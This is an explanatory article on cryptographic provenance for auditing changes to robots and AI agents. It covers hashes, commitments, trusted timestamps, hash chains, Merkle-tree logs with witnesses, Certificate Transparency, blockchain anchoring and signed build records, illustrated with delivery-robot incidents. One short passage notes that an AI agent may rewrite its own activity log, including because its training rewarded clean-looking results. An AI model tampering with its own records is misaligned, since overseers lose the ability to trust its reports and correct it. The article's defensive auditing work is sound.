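# Provenance Records and Cryptographic Verification for Auditing Changes to Autonomous Systems

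## What an auditor needs to know about a change, and the cryptographic tools that help

Robots, self-driving vehicles, armed drones and AI agents (AI models that use tools such as a browser or a code editor to act over many steps) keep changing after they enter service, as their makers update software, retrain models and adjust settings. A provenance record shows where a system or file came from, and who did what to it and when. Accident investigators, courts and regulators need such records, but the company whose conduct is in question usually wrote them. Cryptography, the mathematics of protecting data against forgery and eavesdropping, lets an outsider check some parts of these records without taking the company's word.

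Suppose an operator runs a fleet of robots that deliver groceries along pavements. A neural network steers each robot, and the network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training. On Monday the operator fine-tunes this navigation model by training it further on recordings from a city with unfamiliar crossings, which changes the weights. The fleet downloads the result as version 8 on Wednesday night, and on Friday one of the robots hits a pedestrian.

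An investigator will want to know which version was running. It may not have been version 8, since the robot could have been out of signal on Wednesday or gone back to version 7 after a failed installation. In May 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, recalled 1,212 of them over the risk of hitting chains, gates and other barriers, and said that a November 2024 software update had already resolved the issue, according to The Robot Report. If a taxi hit a gate that winter, the outcome of an investigation could depend on whether the taxi had received the update.

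Next the investigator asks how version 8 differed from version 7, and who approved it. Both questions get harder to answer with time. In July 2026 a woman in Tempe, Arizona, sued the robot maker Starship Technologies, alleging that one of its robots had knocked her down in the autumn of 2023, as KYMA reported in *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). Starship continually trains its models on data from about 200 million road crossings, according to estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*. The model that steered a robot in 2023 has therefore probably been out of service for years, and a court can examine it only if somebody kept a copy and can show that the copy is genuine.

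The investigator's last question is whether the evidence is complete. This question arose in Tallinn on 26 October 2026, when a Starship robot entered a crossing against a red light and a city bus braked hard and hit it. Up to nine passengers were hurt. *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026) reported that the robot was gone before the police came. Starship responded that its telemetry, the data a robot sends back to the company, showed the robot at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a register built on press reports. Both accounts can be true if the robot waited and then drove off. *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (Kaper, 2026) noted that a camera on the bus filmed the collision.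 A board member of the city's transport company said in Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) that it was up to the police to find out why the robot drove away. Starship's telemetry is probably the most detailed evidence on that question.

### What can change

Fine-tuning is one of several ways to alter such a system, and they leave different traces.

- Code is the set of instructions that programmers write. An auditor can lay two versions side by side and read the difference line by line.
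- Weights are numbers, often millions or billions of them. Fine-tuning may shift nearly all of them slightly, and nobody can read from the shifts that the robot now brakes later at crossings.
- Settings and prompts include values such as the top speed and, in systems built on language models, the standing instructions in ordinary words. A change of one character here can matter more than a month of training.
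- Connected tools are services that the system calls on, such as a map or another company's AI model. They can change on somebody else's computer while every file on the robot stays the same.
- Memory is what the system keeps from one task to the next, for instance a list of kerbs that it found blocked. It changes during ordinary work, without a release and without anyone's approval.

Code, weights and settings usually reach the robot as files released on a particular date, which the tools below handle well. For a map service, the operator can at best store the answers the robot received. The operator needs to copy the robot's memory repeatedly, because a copy made on Monday may be out of date by Friday.

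### Hashes

A hash is a short value of fixed length that a computer calculates from data, in such a way that finding different data with the same value is infeasible. The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns a one-line note and a file of many gigabytes alike into 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. Suppose that one settings file on the robot holds a single character, the speed level, and that somebody changes it from 1 to 2. The two hashes are:

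| Content of the file | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6b86b273ff34fce19d6b804eff5a3f5747ada4eaa22f1d49c01e52ddb7875b4b |
| 2 | d4735e3a265e16eee03f59718b9b5d03019c07d8b6c51f90da3a666eec13ab35 |

An investigator who obtained the hash of version 8 before the crash can compare it with the hash of the weights file on the damaged robot. If the hashes match, the file is identical to version 8, bit for bit. If they don't, she can't tell how much the file differs, because changing a single bit alters the hash as thoroughly as replacing the entire model.

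The definition has to cover a forger who makes both files. An outsider who wants to replace the genuine version 8 must find a second file that matches its existing hash. The operator has an easier task because it can prepare a careful model to show the auditor and a hasty one to use on the street, then vary both until their hashes match. With SHA-256, a brute-force search for such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. At the Bitcoin network's 2015 rate of about 300 quadrillion hashes a second, the search would take about 36 trillion years.

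### Signatures, commitments and timestamps

A digital signature provides evidence of approval, which a hash alone does not, because anyone can compute a hash. The operator's release manager holds a secret key, and anyone else can have the matching public key. Her computer calculates a signature from the secret key and the hash of version 8. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this data. The robot can make the same check before it installs an update, and refuse the update if the check fails.

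The signature ties the file to a key, but linking that key to a named person or company takes further evidence, commonly a certificate in which an authority vouches for the link. If six engineers share the key, nobody can tell from the signature which of them used it. The signature also doesn't show that the release manager tested the model or that this particular robot ever loaded it.

Operators often refuse to hand over weights at all, because competitors would like to have them. A commitment is a way round this: a published value that fixes the data now and lets its owner reveal the data later without being able to swap it. Scientists once used anagrams for the purpose. Robert Hooke first published his law of springs as "ceiiinosssttuv", and only later gave the solution, *ut tensio sic vis* (as the extension, so the force). An anagram binds its author loosely, since the same letters may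 spell other sentences. A hash binds much more tightly, but it can give away short or predictable data. Anyone who sees the first hash in the table above can try 1, 2, 3 and so on, and will soon know the robot's speed level. The operator therefore draws a long random number r, joins it to the data m, and publishes

c = hash(r, m).

On the day of release, the operator publishes such a value, c, for the weights and settings, m, of version 8. After the crash, it gives the investigator r and m in confidence, and she recomputes c to check that it matches the published value. The operator cannot pass off a safer model as version 8, because it has no r that would make that model match c.

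So far, the auditor has only the operator's word for the day of release. Trusted timestamping has a third party vouch for the date, and the common internet standard for it is Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. The operator sends a hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and a serial number, signs the whole and returns it as a token. Under the standard, the authority must not examine the hash beyond checking its length and the hash function named with it, and must not put the customer's identity in the token. Because the authority sees only the hash, the model stays secret, but the token can show only that data with this hash existed before the stated time, not how long before. A log written on Saturday about Friday's crash, for example, still gets a valid Saturday timestamp. To show that a record is no older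 than its stated date, its writer has to include something that nobody could have known earlier, such as that day's closing share prices.

Clock error also matters when events are close together in time. If two tokens are each accurate to within one second, Adams and colleagues allow a conclusion about their order only when their times differ by more than two seconds, unless the authority separately guarantees the order. This limit may prevent an investigator from determining whether a remote change of settings came before or after the robot's last log entry.

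Timestamps also keep old signatures usable. Say the release manager leaves in June and the company has her certificate revoked. In September the investigator finds her signature on version 8 and must decide whether she signed while she still had authority. If the operator had the signature itself timestamped within minutes or hours of signing, the token shows that she did, provided its time falls within the certificate's validity period and before the revocation.

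All this depends on the authority keeping its signing key secret. A thief could use the key to issue tokens with any date, so Adams and colleagues warn that once it is stolen, no token signed with it can be trusted. To tell genuine tokens from backdated ones, they suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues, or that the customer get a second token from a different authority.

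### Integrity, completeness and accuracy

An auditor wants a record to have integrity (its entries have not been altered since they were written), completeness (nothing was left out) and accuracy (the entries were true when written). Hashes, signatures, commitments and timestamps secure integrity but do very little for completeness or accuracy.

Suppose the operator hands over forty daily log files, each with a valid signature and a timestamp from the evening of the same day. If every check succeeds, the investigator can be confident that nobody has edited the files since they were timestamped. But suppose an engineer also raised the robot's speed level by remote command during that period and recorded it nowhere. The checks cannot detect this change, because a hash exists only for data that somebody chose to hash. If the operator numbers its log entries, a later deletion will leave a gap,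 but an event that was never given a number will not. The timestamping authority's serial numbers cannot reveal the missing event either, because they run across all its customers and the tokens carry no names.

Records are probably inaccurate more often through error than through dishonesty. In March 2026 a Serve Robotics delivery robot drove into a glass bus shelter in Chicago, and the company said that all three of the robot's sensor systems had failed to detect the wall, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567*. A log of those readings would presumably show a clear path, and signing it would preserve the error. The Machine Record reports that Starship attributed the red-light crossing in Tallinn to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. If the robot logged a green light, that entry could be false even if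 nobody altered it. Starship also announced software changes after the crash, according to the AI Incident Database's *Starship Technologies* page, so the software that misread the signal needs to be kept along with the log.

Only evidence from outside the record can test its accuracy. After a Starship robot knocked over an employee at Arizona State University, police reported that video footage confirmed the employee's account that the robot had reversed into them, driven a short way off and reversed again. The company's spokesperson, as reproduced in the AI Incident Database, said that the robot had moved at very low speed after detecting an oncoming vehicle. The robot's own log could show whether its software registered a vehicle, but checking whether a vehicle was actually there requires outside evidence such as the video.

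### Who might falsify the record

An outside attacker might break into the operator's servers and rewrite the logs, perhaps to hide tampering with an update. Signatures were designed to guard against this kind of attacker, who cannot sign the altered logs without the secret key. If the operator has also stored hashes of the original logs with someone else, anyone who compares them with the altered logs can detect the change. An attacker who steals the key can sign the altered logs, so careful operators keep signing keys in separate hardware.

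The system itself can also corrupt its record. A delivery robot with a wrong clock will misdate everything it does. An AI agent with permission to write files can often write to its own log, and may do so because of a fault or because its training rewarded results that looked clean. An honest operator can remedy this by keeping the log on another machine and the signing key out of the system's reach.

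A dishonest operator is the hardest case for these defences because it holds the secret keys, so its false entries carry genuine signatures. It also decides which events the robot logs and which files the investigator receives, and after an injury it has money and reputation at stake. Yet investigators usually need its help. When a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, California, the US National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation and listed the local police department and Waymo as the two parties to it. Including Waymo makes sense because its engineers know how to read the car's data, but the investigators then depend on a firm with an interest in the result.

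Timestamps do not stop such an operator from preparing conflicting records and choosing between them later. On the Wednesday of the update, it can draw up one record stating that the robot runs version 7 and another stating that it runs version 8, and have both stamped by an authority that reads neither. After Friday's crash, it produces whichever is more convenient and destroys the other. The record it produces has a genuine token, the right date and a matching hash. To catch this, an outsider must be able to see how many records the operator lodged that day. That requires a public log, typically built on a Merkle tree (a tree of hashes whose top value fixes every entry beneath it).

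## Append-only logs and blockchains

An operator that has obtained timestamps on two conflicting records can wait for a crash and then choose which one to present. An append-only log prevents this by putting all records into one sequence and letting outsiders detect if the operator later changes or removes any of them.

### Hash chains

The oldest way to build such a sequence is a hash chain, in which each new hash covers the new entry and the hash before it:

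h_i = H(h_{i−1}, entry_i)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and h_0 is an agreed starting value. Suppose the operator of the delivery robots chains its forty daily log files. Anyone with a genuine copy of h_40 can check all forty files by recomputing the chain from the start, because changing one character in the day 3 file changes h_3, then h_4, and so on up to h_40.

The operator can also recompute the chain. If it rewrites day 3 and recalculates h_3 to h_40, which takes an ordinary computer minutes at most, the new chain is as consistent as the old one. The fraud can be detected only if someone outside the company has kept one of the values it replaced. A regulator who recorded h_10 on day 10 will see that the new chain has a different value there. But h_10 doesn't depend on day 25, so she couldn't use it to detect a change to that day's record. Outsiders therefore need to keep collecting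 new values.

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, found a way to spread these values among the customers of a timestamping service. When customer id_n sends in the hash y_n at time t_n, as request number n, the service signs the certificate

C_n = (n, t_n, id_n, y_n; L_n), where L_n = (t_{n−1}, id_{n−1}, y_{n−1}, H(L_{n−1})).

The linking part, L_n, repeats the details of the previous request and adds a hash of the link before it. Once the next request comes in, the service also sends the customer the identity of the next requester. A court that doubts a certificate can ask the next requester for her certificate, which must contain the hash from the doubted one, and can repeat the check with as many later customers as it likes.

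The service cannot back-date a document, because it would have to insert the document's hash into certificates that other people already hold. It cannot post-date one either, because a certificate for a future date would have to include requests that nobody has made yet. Haber and Stornetta concede that one fraud remains possible, a fake chain of certificates longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check.

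Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme without a central service. A pseudorandom generator uses the document's hash to select k other customers, each of whom signs the hash and the time. A forger needs a document whose hash selects only accomplices. If one customer in ten is corrupt and k is 20, the forger has to try about 10²⁰ hashes. The drawback is that customers must answer signing requests at once, while the linked scheme requires them to keep their certificates for years. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) reduced the burden of the linked scheme by using trees, which combine many requests under a single hash that the service can publish. Haber and Stornetta's company, Surety, later printed such hashes in the classified pages of *The New York Times*.

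A thief could also open a robot left alone on a pavement and rewrite its log. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee studied this problem in the 1990s and called the required property forward integrity. It means that an intruder cannot alter entries made before the break-in without being detected. The robot starts with a secret key K_1, which the operator's head office also holds, and uses it to compute a tag for each entry. At the end of each period, it derives the next key with a one-way function, K_{i+1} = F(K_i), and erases the old one. A thief who breaks in during period 50 finds K_50 and can forge entries from then on, but he cannot work back to K_49. He could still cut off the end of the log, so *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data* lists detecting truncated logs among the requirements for such schemes.

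The protection starts only when the robot computes the tag. Common audit software holds new entries in a queue before writing them to disk, and a fast intruder can alter an entry while it waits. One remedy is to tag each entry inside the operating system's kernel before it joins the queue. In its designers' tests, programs that write many log entries ran 8 to 11 per cent slower with this method.

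Forward integrity does not protect against an operator that was dishonest from the start, because the operator can keep K_1. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, therefore treat the log keeper as untrustworthy throughout and rely on outside auditors. Audits then need to be efficient, but a hash chain is inefficient to audit because an auditor needs every link between an entry from March and today's hash to check that the entry belongs to the chain.

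### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the same check cheap. Suppose that on Wednesday night the operator's log has six entries, the last of which records the release of version 8 and its hash. By Friday evening there are eight entries, and the tree looks like this:

```
                    root
                /          \
          h1234              h5678
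          /   \              /   \
       h12     h34        h56     h78
       / \     / \        / \     / \
     h1   h2 h3   h4    h5   h6 h7   h8
```

At the bottom, h6 is the hash of entry 6. One level up, h56 is the hash of h5 joined to h6. The pairing continues up to the root, which the operator signs and publishes.

To prove that entry 6 is in the log, the operator sends the investigator the entry and three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. She then computes

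h6 = H(entry 6)
h56 = H(h5, h6)
h5678 = H(h56, h78)
root = H(h1234, h5678)

and compares the result with the published root. This is an inclusion proof. If the roots match, entry 6 is in the log at that position, and she has not had to see the other seven entries. To fake the proof, the operator would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, prescribes adding a zero byte before a log entry and a one byte before a pair of hashes when hashing them. Without these different prefixes, a forger could present a pair of hashes as a single log entry.

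The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the log's length adds only one level. For 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof consists of 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose a city official saved the root, H(h1234, h56), on Wednesday night, when the log had six entries. On Friday the operator sends her h1234, h56 and h78. She recomputes Wednesday's root from h1234 and h56. Then she joins h56 to h78, joins h1234 to the result, and gets Friday's root. Both calculations use h1234 and h56 for the first six entries, so those entries have not changed. If the operator had rewritten entry 3 after the crash, h1234 would have changed, and no set of hashes could have reproduced both roots. For a log of n entries, such a proof takes at most log₂ n + 1 hashes, rounded up, or 21 for the log of 1,048,576.

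Crosby and Wallach built and tested a log of this kind. They recorded four million events from thirteen servers in their department over 106 hours, then replayed the recording twenty times to fill a log of 80 million. A proof that a randomly chosen event was in the log took about 3 kilobytes. With a hash chain, the same proof would have required 40 million hashes on average, or 800 megabytes.

Running on one processor core, the prototype added 1,750 events a second and spent 83 per cent of its time signing a new root after each event. It could add an estimated 10,500 a second if other hardware did the signing. It generated 8,600 proofs a second for recent events, which were still in memory, but only 32 a second for events scattered across the disk. Even the slower rate would be ample for an accident investigation, which may need a few hundred proofs. The tree took up 13.6 gigabytes, nearly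 as much as the 14.0 gigabytes of events. The prototype used the hash function SHA-1, which researchers broke in 2017, so a log built today would use SHA-256, which produces somewhat longer hashes.

An investigator usually wants every entry of one kind, such as all remote settings changes, and wants to be sure the operator has withheld none. Crosby and Wallach solved this by adding flags to the tree. Whoever logs a settings change flags its entry, every node above that entry also carries the flag, and the hashes cover the flags. When the operator hands over its list, it must open every flagged branch down to the entries but may send only a hash for each of the others. The investigator rejects the list if any unopened branch has a flag.

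Operators can use the same method to delete old entries and prove that they deleted only what the rules allow. In one test, the researchers kept the events of a single server and discarded the other 98 per cent. The remaining log, including proofs, was 2.3 per cent of its original size. The method depends on honest flagging, because a settings change that an engineer logs without the flag will not appear in the list.

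### Split views and witnesses

Each of these proofs refers to a particular root, and an operator can sign more than one. In a deception called a split view, it could keep one log in which the robot stayed on version 7 and another in which it installed version 8, then show one to the police and the other to the city. Both logs would pass every check above. An honest log has only one root for a given number of entries, so two different signed roots for the same number are enough to prove the deception, provided that someone sees both.

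Consistency proofs make the deception hard to maintain. Once the police have saved a root from the false log, they will accept a later root only if it extends the saved one, so the operator has to keep serving them the false log. Cox points out in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) that a single mistake is enough to expose the deception, for example if the victim connects through a different network or compares logs with another reader. But that mistake may take time to happen, and an investigator may not want to wait for it.

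Readers could compare roots with one another, which is called gossip, but few would do it and the method scales badly. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) instead uses witnesses, independent parties that countersign a log's current root. A witness stores only the last root it signed for each log. To get a new root signed, the operator sends the witness a consistency proof from the old one, and the witness signs if the proof is valid. Readers reject any root without enough witness signatures. Because an honest witness never signs two conflicting roots, this can prevent a split view rather than only expose it afterwards, and the witnesses don't need to communicate with one another.

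Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a working example, a public directory of encryption keys whose users require signatures from two of three witnesses. Collecting these signatures delays a new root by less than a second. The witnesses also add a timestamp, so the operator cannot hide recent entries by showing someone an old root.

The number of signatures needs some care. Let there be n witnesses, of which f would sign both versions of a log. An honest witness signs at most one version, so the two versions together can collect at most n + f signatures. If ordinary users require c signatures, and the people who inspect the log's contents require m, a split view is impossible when

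c + m > n + f.

In Valsorda's example, users accept signatures from any three of ten witnesses, so inspectors must see signatures from at least eight, since 3 + 8 is more than 10. By the same formula, his own two-out-of-three rule fails if one witness cheats and inspectors also check only two signatures, because 2 + 2 is not more than 3 + 1. One of the three witnesses belongs to Geomys, which runs the directory. That may be acceptable in a demonstration, but a robot operator should not be able to count its own witness towards the total unless inspectors require all three signatures.

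Witnesses are still scarce. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that fifteen small purpose-built devices are running, hosted by volunteers. An earlier version of the network covered logs including those for Go packages, Android and Sigstore, a software signing service. A single Google team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all fifteen devices, and the article calls for more independent organisations. According to Transparency.dev, the team was still preparing its own production witness in April 2026.

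*Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) proposes a design for messaging apps that doesn't need witnesses. Users send signed roots to their contacts through the same server they distrust. This is difficult when a user loses her phone and needs a new key, because the server could substitute a false key and cut her off from everyone else. Her contacts therefore accept the new key only after a majority of her other contacts have confirmed it, and she has to meet one contact in person or reach one through another channel. The protocol isn't ready for use because its security proof assumes that all users are always online. It would also suit a robot fleet poorly, since the operator controls every robot and could make them all confirm the same false root.

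Witnesses check how a log grows but don't read its entries, so they will countersign a log that records a disastrous update. Somebody else has to inspect the entries. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people easily forget this step because they take the log as verified after a few successful checks.

### Certificate Transparency

The longest experience with such logs comes from the web. A browser verifies a bank's site by checking that a certificate authority, one of many companies that browser makers trust, has signed a certificate for the site's key. Any authority can sign for any site, so a break-in at one endangers all sites. In 2011, an intruder broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates. Google engineers began work on Certificate Transparency the same year and opened the first log in March 2013.

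Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a preliminary version to several logs. Each log returns a signed promise to add it within a set time of at most 24 hours, and the authority attaches the promises to the finished certificate. Chrome has refused new certificates without such promises since 2018, and Firefox followed on desktop in February 2025. Site owners, or firms they pay, check the new entries for certificates that nobody ordered.

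The browsers' refusal makes the logs nearly complete. An authority can still issue a certificate in secret, but it won't work for most visitors. Valsorda describes a similar rule for the programming language Go, whose standard download command requires an inclusion proof for every package. A robot could likewise reject any update that is not in a public log, which would catch an engineer who neglects to log one. This check would be weaker against a dishonest operator, who may be able to reprogram the robot to remove it, whereas browser makers are independent of the certificate authorities.

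In 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for its own domain that Symantec, then one of the biggest certificate authorities, had issued without permission. Symantec turned out to have issued 187 certificates without the site owners' knowledge, and Chrome required it to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

Problems in a log can go unnoticed if no one reads the entries, as a different case showed ten years later. In September 2025 the internet company Cloudflare learned that Fina, a Croatian authority, had issued a dozen certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public name service. The certificates, the earliest from February 2024, had been in public logs, but Cloudflare admitted that its own monitoring had missed them.

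Logs have also failed. In 2020 intruders reached the signing key of a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert, through a known flaw in server management software. The next year a single flipped bit, probably caused by a hardware fault, corrupted a stored hash in another DigiCert log, Yeti 2022. The log had already signed a root over the wrong value and could not correct it without contradicting that signature, so it had to stop accepting new certificates. Websites kept working because certificates carry signed promises of inclusion from at least two logs. A robot operator with a single log would have had to start a new one and explain the break to every auditor.

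Certificate Transparency is also weaker than a witnessed log in that the browser checks a promise of inclusion but normally sees no proof that the certificate was logged. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log could show different views to different clients, and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. Their version 2.0 lets websites supply inclusion proofs directly, but the industry has not adopted it.

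Unlike certificates, a robot maker's updates are not public. The maker can log a commitment to each update instead of the update itself, but it then has to keep the contents safe. Valsorda, who logs only hashes of his users' keys, stores each original before adding its hash to the log, because losing an original would look the same as refusing to hand over something incriminating. He also notes that an inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not that it is the latest one. A robot could receive a valid proof for version 7 after version 8 had replaced it.

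### What a blockchain adds

A witnessed log still has one operator, which can refuse an entry or shut the log down. A blockchain gives no single party either power. It is a hash chain of blocks, each holding a batch of entries summarized by a Merkle root. Many computers, called nodes, keep copies of the chain and add blocks under shared rules. The design draws heavily on linked timestamps, and three of the eight references in the paper that introduced Bitcoin are to work by Haber, Stornetta and a colleague.

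In Bitcoin, nodes compete to find a number that gives the next block a sufficiently rare hash, and all of them accept the chain that took the most computing work. To rewrite an old block, a forger has to redo the work for that block and every later one faster than the rest of the network adds new blocks, which takes more computing power than all the honest participants have together.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists agreement among nodes, availability and resistance to censorship among the strengths of blockchains. Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, although other chains have had several. Blockchains have no built-in secrecy, and they cannot establish that an entry is true. Services called oracles bring outside data onto a chain, but according to the survey, an oracle can show which website a weather report came from, not whether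 it rained.

Anyone can join a public chain such as Bitcoin. In a permissioned chain, the nodes are run by named organisations, such as the robot maker, the operator, an insurer and the city. Such groups commonly use agreement protocols that work as long as fewer than a third of the members cheat, so four members can tolerate one cheat and seven can tolerate two. This protection disappears if one contractor runs all the nodes. Allen and colleagues remark that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised only in name.

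The figures below are approximate, and for public chains they describe Bitcoin. Newer public chains are faster and hold more.

| | Public chain | Permissioned chain | Witnessed log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A fee for every transaction, higher when demand is high | Several members' servers and a contract between them | One server; some public witnesses are free |
| Delay | About 10 minutes for a block, an hour for cautious users | Usually seconds | Under a second for the signatures in Valsorda's directory |
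| Capacity | About 7 transactions a second | Hundreds to thousands a second | 1,750 entries a second on one core in Crosby and Wallach's test |
| Whom users must trust | No group with most of the computing power | More than two-thirds of the members | Enough witnesses, and the operator to stay online |

### Anchoring

A fleet of 1,000 robots that each write one log entry a second produces 86.4 million entries a day. At seven transactions a second, Bitcoin would need about 143 days to record them, even if nobody else used it. Anchoring avoids this problem because the operator keeps its own Merkle tree of the entries and puts only the root on the chain. If the operator does this once an hour, it makes 24 transactions a day, however many entries there are. An investigator checks an entry with an inclusion proof up to the root, then checks that the root is in a block. Some developers of AI agents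 anchor their activity logs in the same way.

The operator can still rewrite entries it has not yet anchored. If a robot hits someone at 2:10 p.m. and the next root is due at 3:00, the operator has 50 minutes to revise the unanchored entries. Anchoring more often shortens this window but costs more in fees. Bitcoin's block timing also limits how short the window can be, because a root counts only once it is in a block.

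Anchoring does not by itself rule out a split view either. The operator can put the roots of two different logs on the chain in separate transactions and tell each investigator about only one of them. Catena, published by Alin Tomescu and Srinivas Devadas in 2017, prevents this by requiring each transaction with a root to spend a coin that the previous one created. Bitcoin does not let anyone spend the same coin twice, so the roots form a sequence that cannot branch, and investigators only need to agree on where it begins.

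*Contour* (2017) uses Bitcoin in a similar way, to let people check that they have the same software its publisher released to everyone. Its participants send each other single messages instead of repeatedly comparing roots. According to the paper, this makes it much more expensive for an attacker who controls a victim's connection to show a false log undetected, because the attacker has to imitate the blockchain as well as the log, and producing convincing Bitcoin blocks takes substantial computation.

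### Robots that run a blockchain

Volker Strobel, Alexandre Pacheco and Marco Dorigo, at the Université libre de Bruxelles, run blockchains on the robots themselves. They study swarms, which are groups of simple robots that work without a leader, and the problems that a few broken or malicious members can cause. In experiments published in 2023, up to 24 physical robots maintained a shared blockchain on their onboard computers while jointly estimating a feature of their surroundings.

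To submit an estimate, a robot had to stake tokens. A smart contract, a program that every node of the chain runs identically, compared the estimates and rewarded robots whose estimates were close to the consensus at the expense of those whose estimates were far off. Faulty robots ran out of tokens and lost their influence on the result. The researchers also simulated swarms of more than 100 robots to see how the method scales. The group has since applied the approach to federated learning, in which robots train a model on their own data and merge the results, so that a few harmful contributions cannot spoil the shared model.

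These experiments were designed to get a good decision from an unreliable group, and the record for a later auditor is a by-product. They still come closer to testing accuracy than anything else in this section, because the contract compares each robot's report with those of its neighbours. The comparison works only if the robots make different mistakes. If ten robots with the same software had been at the red light in Tallinn, they might all have reported green, and the contract would have penalised any other robot that correctly reported red.

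### Whether an audit needs a blockchain

Under a widely used test that Karl Wüst and Arthur Gervais proposed in 2018, a blockchain makes sense when several parties have to write to a shared record, do not trust one another, and have no trusted third party that is always available. Most audits of robots don't meet the first condition, because only the operator writes to the record. Outsiders need to know that there is one history and that the operator hasn't rewritten it, and a witnessed log gives them that with less overhead. A blockchain would not make the operator's entries more truthful or complete.

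Defenders of blockchains can answer that there is often no trusted third party. A government investigating its own drones may not accept foreign witnesses, and domestic witnesses may be afraid to refuse to sign. Only a handful of organisations run witnesses today, so the worry is reasonable even for companies, and it is a reason to anchor the log in a public chain as well as use witnesses. An hourly anchor costs little and adds a second defence that does not depend on the witnesses.

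Some records have several writers. If delivery robots from three companies share a pavement with the city's own maintenance machines, and two of them collide, each company has a reason to reject a log that a rival runs. Either a permissioned chain or four separate logs, with each party acting as a witness for the other three, would suit this case. Separate logs are simpler to run, but they don't establish the order of events across companies, which a shared chain does to within the few seconds it takes to add a block. After a collision at walking pace, the disputed events may be only a few seconds apart, and investigators would have to go back to the robots' own clocks.

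The best argument for a public chain is probably its permanence. The woman in Tempe sued almost three years after she says the robot hit her, and a start-up can go bankrupt in less time. Its log server would then go offline, but a root hash stored on Bitcoin would remain. The hash would be useless without the log entries it was computed from, so an insurer or regulator would have to hold a copy of the log from the start.

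## Signed records of how software and model files were made

A log entry for version 8 identifies the exact file that the operator released, but an investigator also needs to know how the operator made it. A signature on the finished file does not show that. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders broke into the system that built Orion, a network management program, and added malicious code to its updates. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) reports that the company distributed the updates with its genuine signature and that roughly 18,000 organisations downloaded them. Customers who checked the signature would have found it valid.

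The remedy is to sign records of the earlier steps as well. Each signed record contains a file's hash and a claim about the file. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), lists the claims that matter for a model: that it has a certain hash, that a certain process made it from certain inputs, or that it has some property, such as a test score. Recipients decide whether to trust the signer and can withdraw that trust if a claim turns out to be false.

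If the operator signed every step, its records for version 8 could look like this:

| Step | Who signs | What the statement contains | What the receiver checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the training code | The engineer | The changed files, the date and the hash of the previous change | That this engineer may change the code |
| Building the training program | The build service | Hashes of the code and the program, build instructions and settings | That the code is the approved version and the service the expected one |
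| Collecting recordings of crossings | The data team | Hashes of the recordings and where they came from | That training used these recordings |
| Fine-tuning | The training service | Hashes of version 7, the recordings, the program and the new weights | That every input matches an earlier statement |
| Compressing the weights for the robot | Whoever runs the conversion | Hashes before and after, the tool and its settings | That repeating the conversion gives the same file |
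| Release | The release manager | A list of all files with their hashes | That the files on the robot match the list |

The hashes connect the rows. If the fine-tuning statement lists a program whose hash appears in no build statement, somebody trained version 8 with a program of unknown origin.

### Source code and builds

Most programmers keep their code in Git, which stores each change as a "commit" with the author's name and the date. Anyone can type any name there, so the name is evidence only if the author signs the commit. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on only 17.59 per cent of the 5.9 billion commits in World of Code, a large collection of public code. The share signed by authors themselves is probably lower, because the hosting site GitHub adds its own signature to changes that people make through its web pages.

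A build service then turns the code into a program. A common format for recording this step comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). According to Enyedi, a SLSA provenance statement contains the builder's identity, the instructions and parameters of the build, and the hashes of the components used. SLSA also grades builds by how hard it is to forge the statement.

- At level 1, the build produces a provenance statement, with or without a signature. This helps engineers find mistakes but hardly hinders a forger.
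- At level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs the statement, so an engineer can't simply write one on a laptop.
- At level 3, the service also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps its signing key out of reach of the instructions that a build runs.

An intruder who controls the build service itself can still sign false statements at any level. Reproducible builds defend against this by letting an outsider build the same code again and check whether the result has the same hash as the published program. Honest builds often differ for trivial reasons, such as when the build writes the current time into the program or reads files in a different order. Developers remove such details or record them so that others can recreate them. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96 per cent of the packages in Debian, a widely used version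 of Linux, are reproducible in the project's own tests.

Neither SLSA nor a rebuild helps much when a trusted person adds malicious code. In 2024 a developer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool on which nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depend. A contributor had gradually won the maintainers' trust and then hidden the backdoor in test files and build scripts. A provenance statement could have truthfully recorded that an authorised maintainer had made the release.

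### Checking the order of the steps with in-toto

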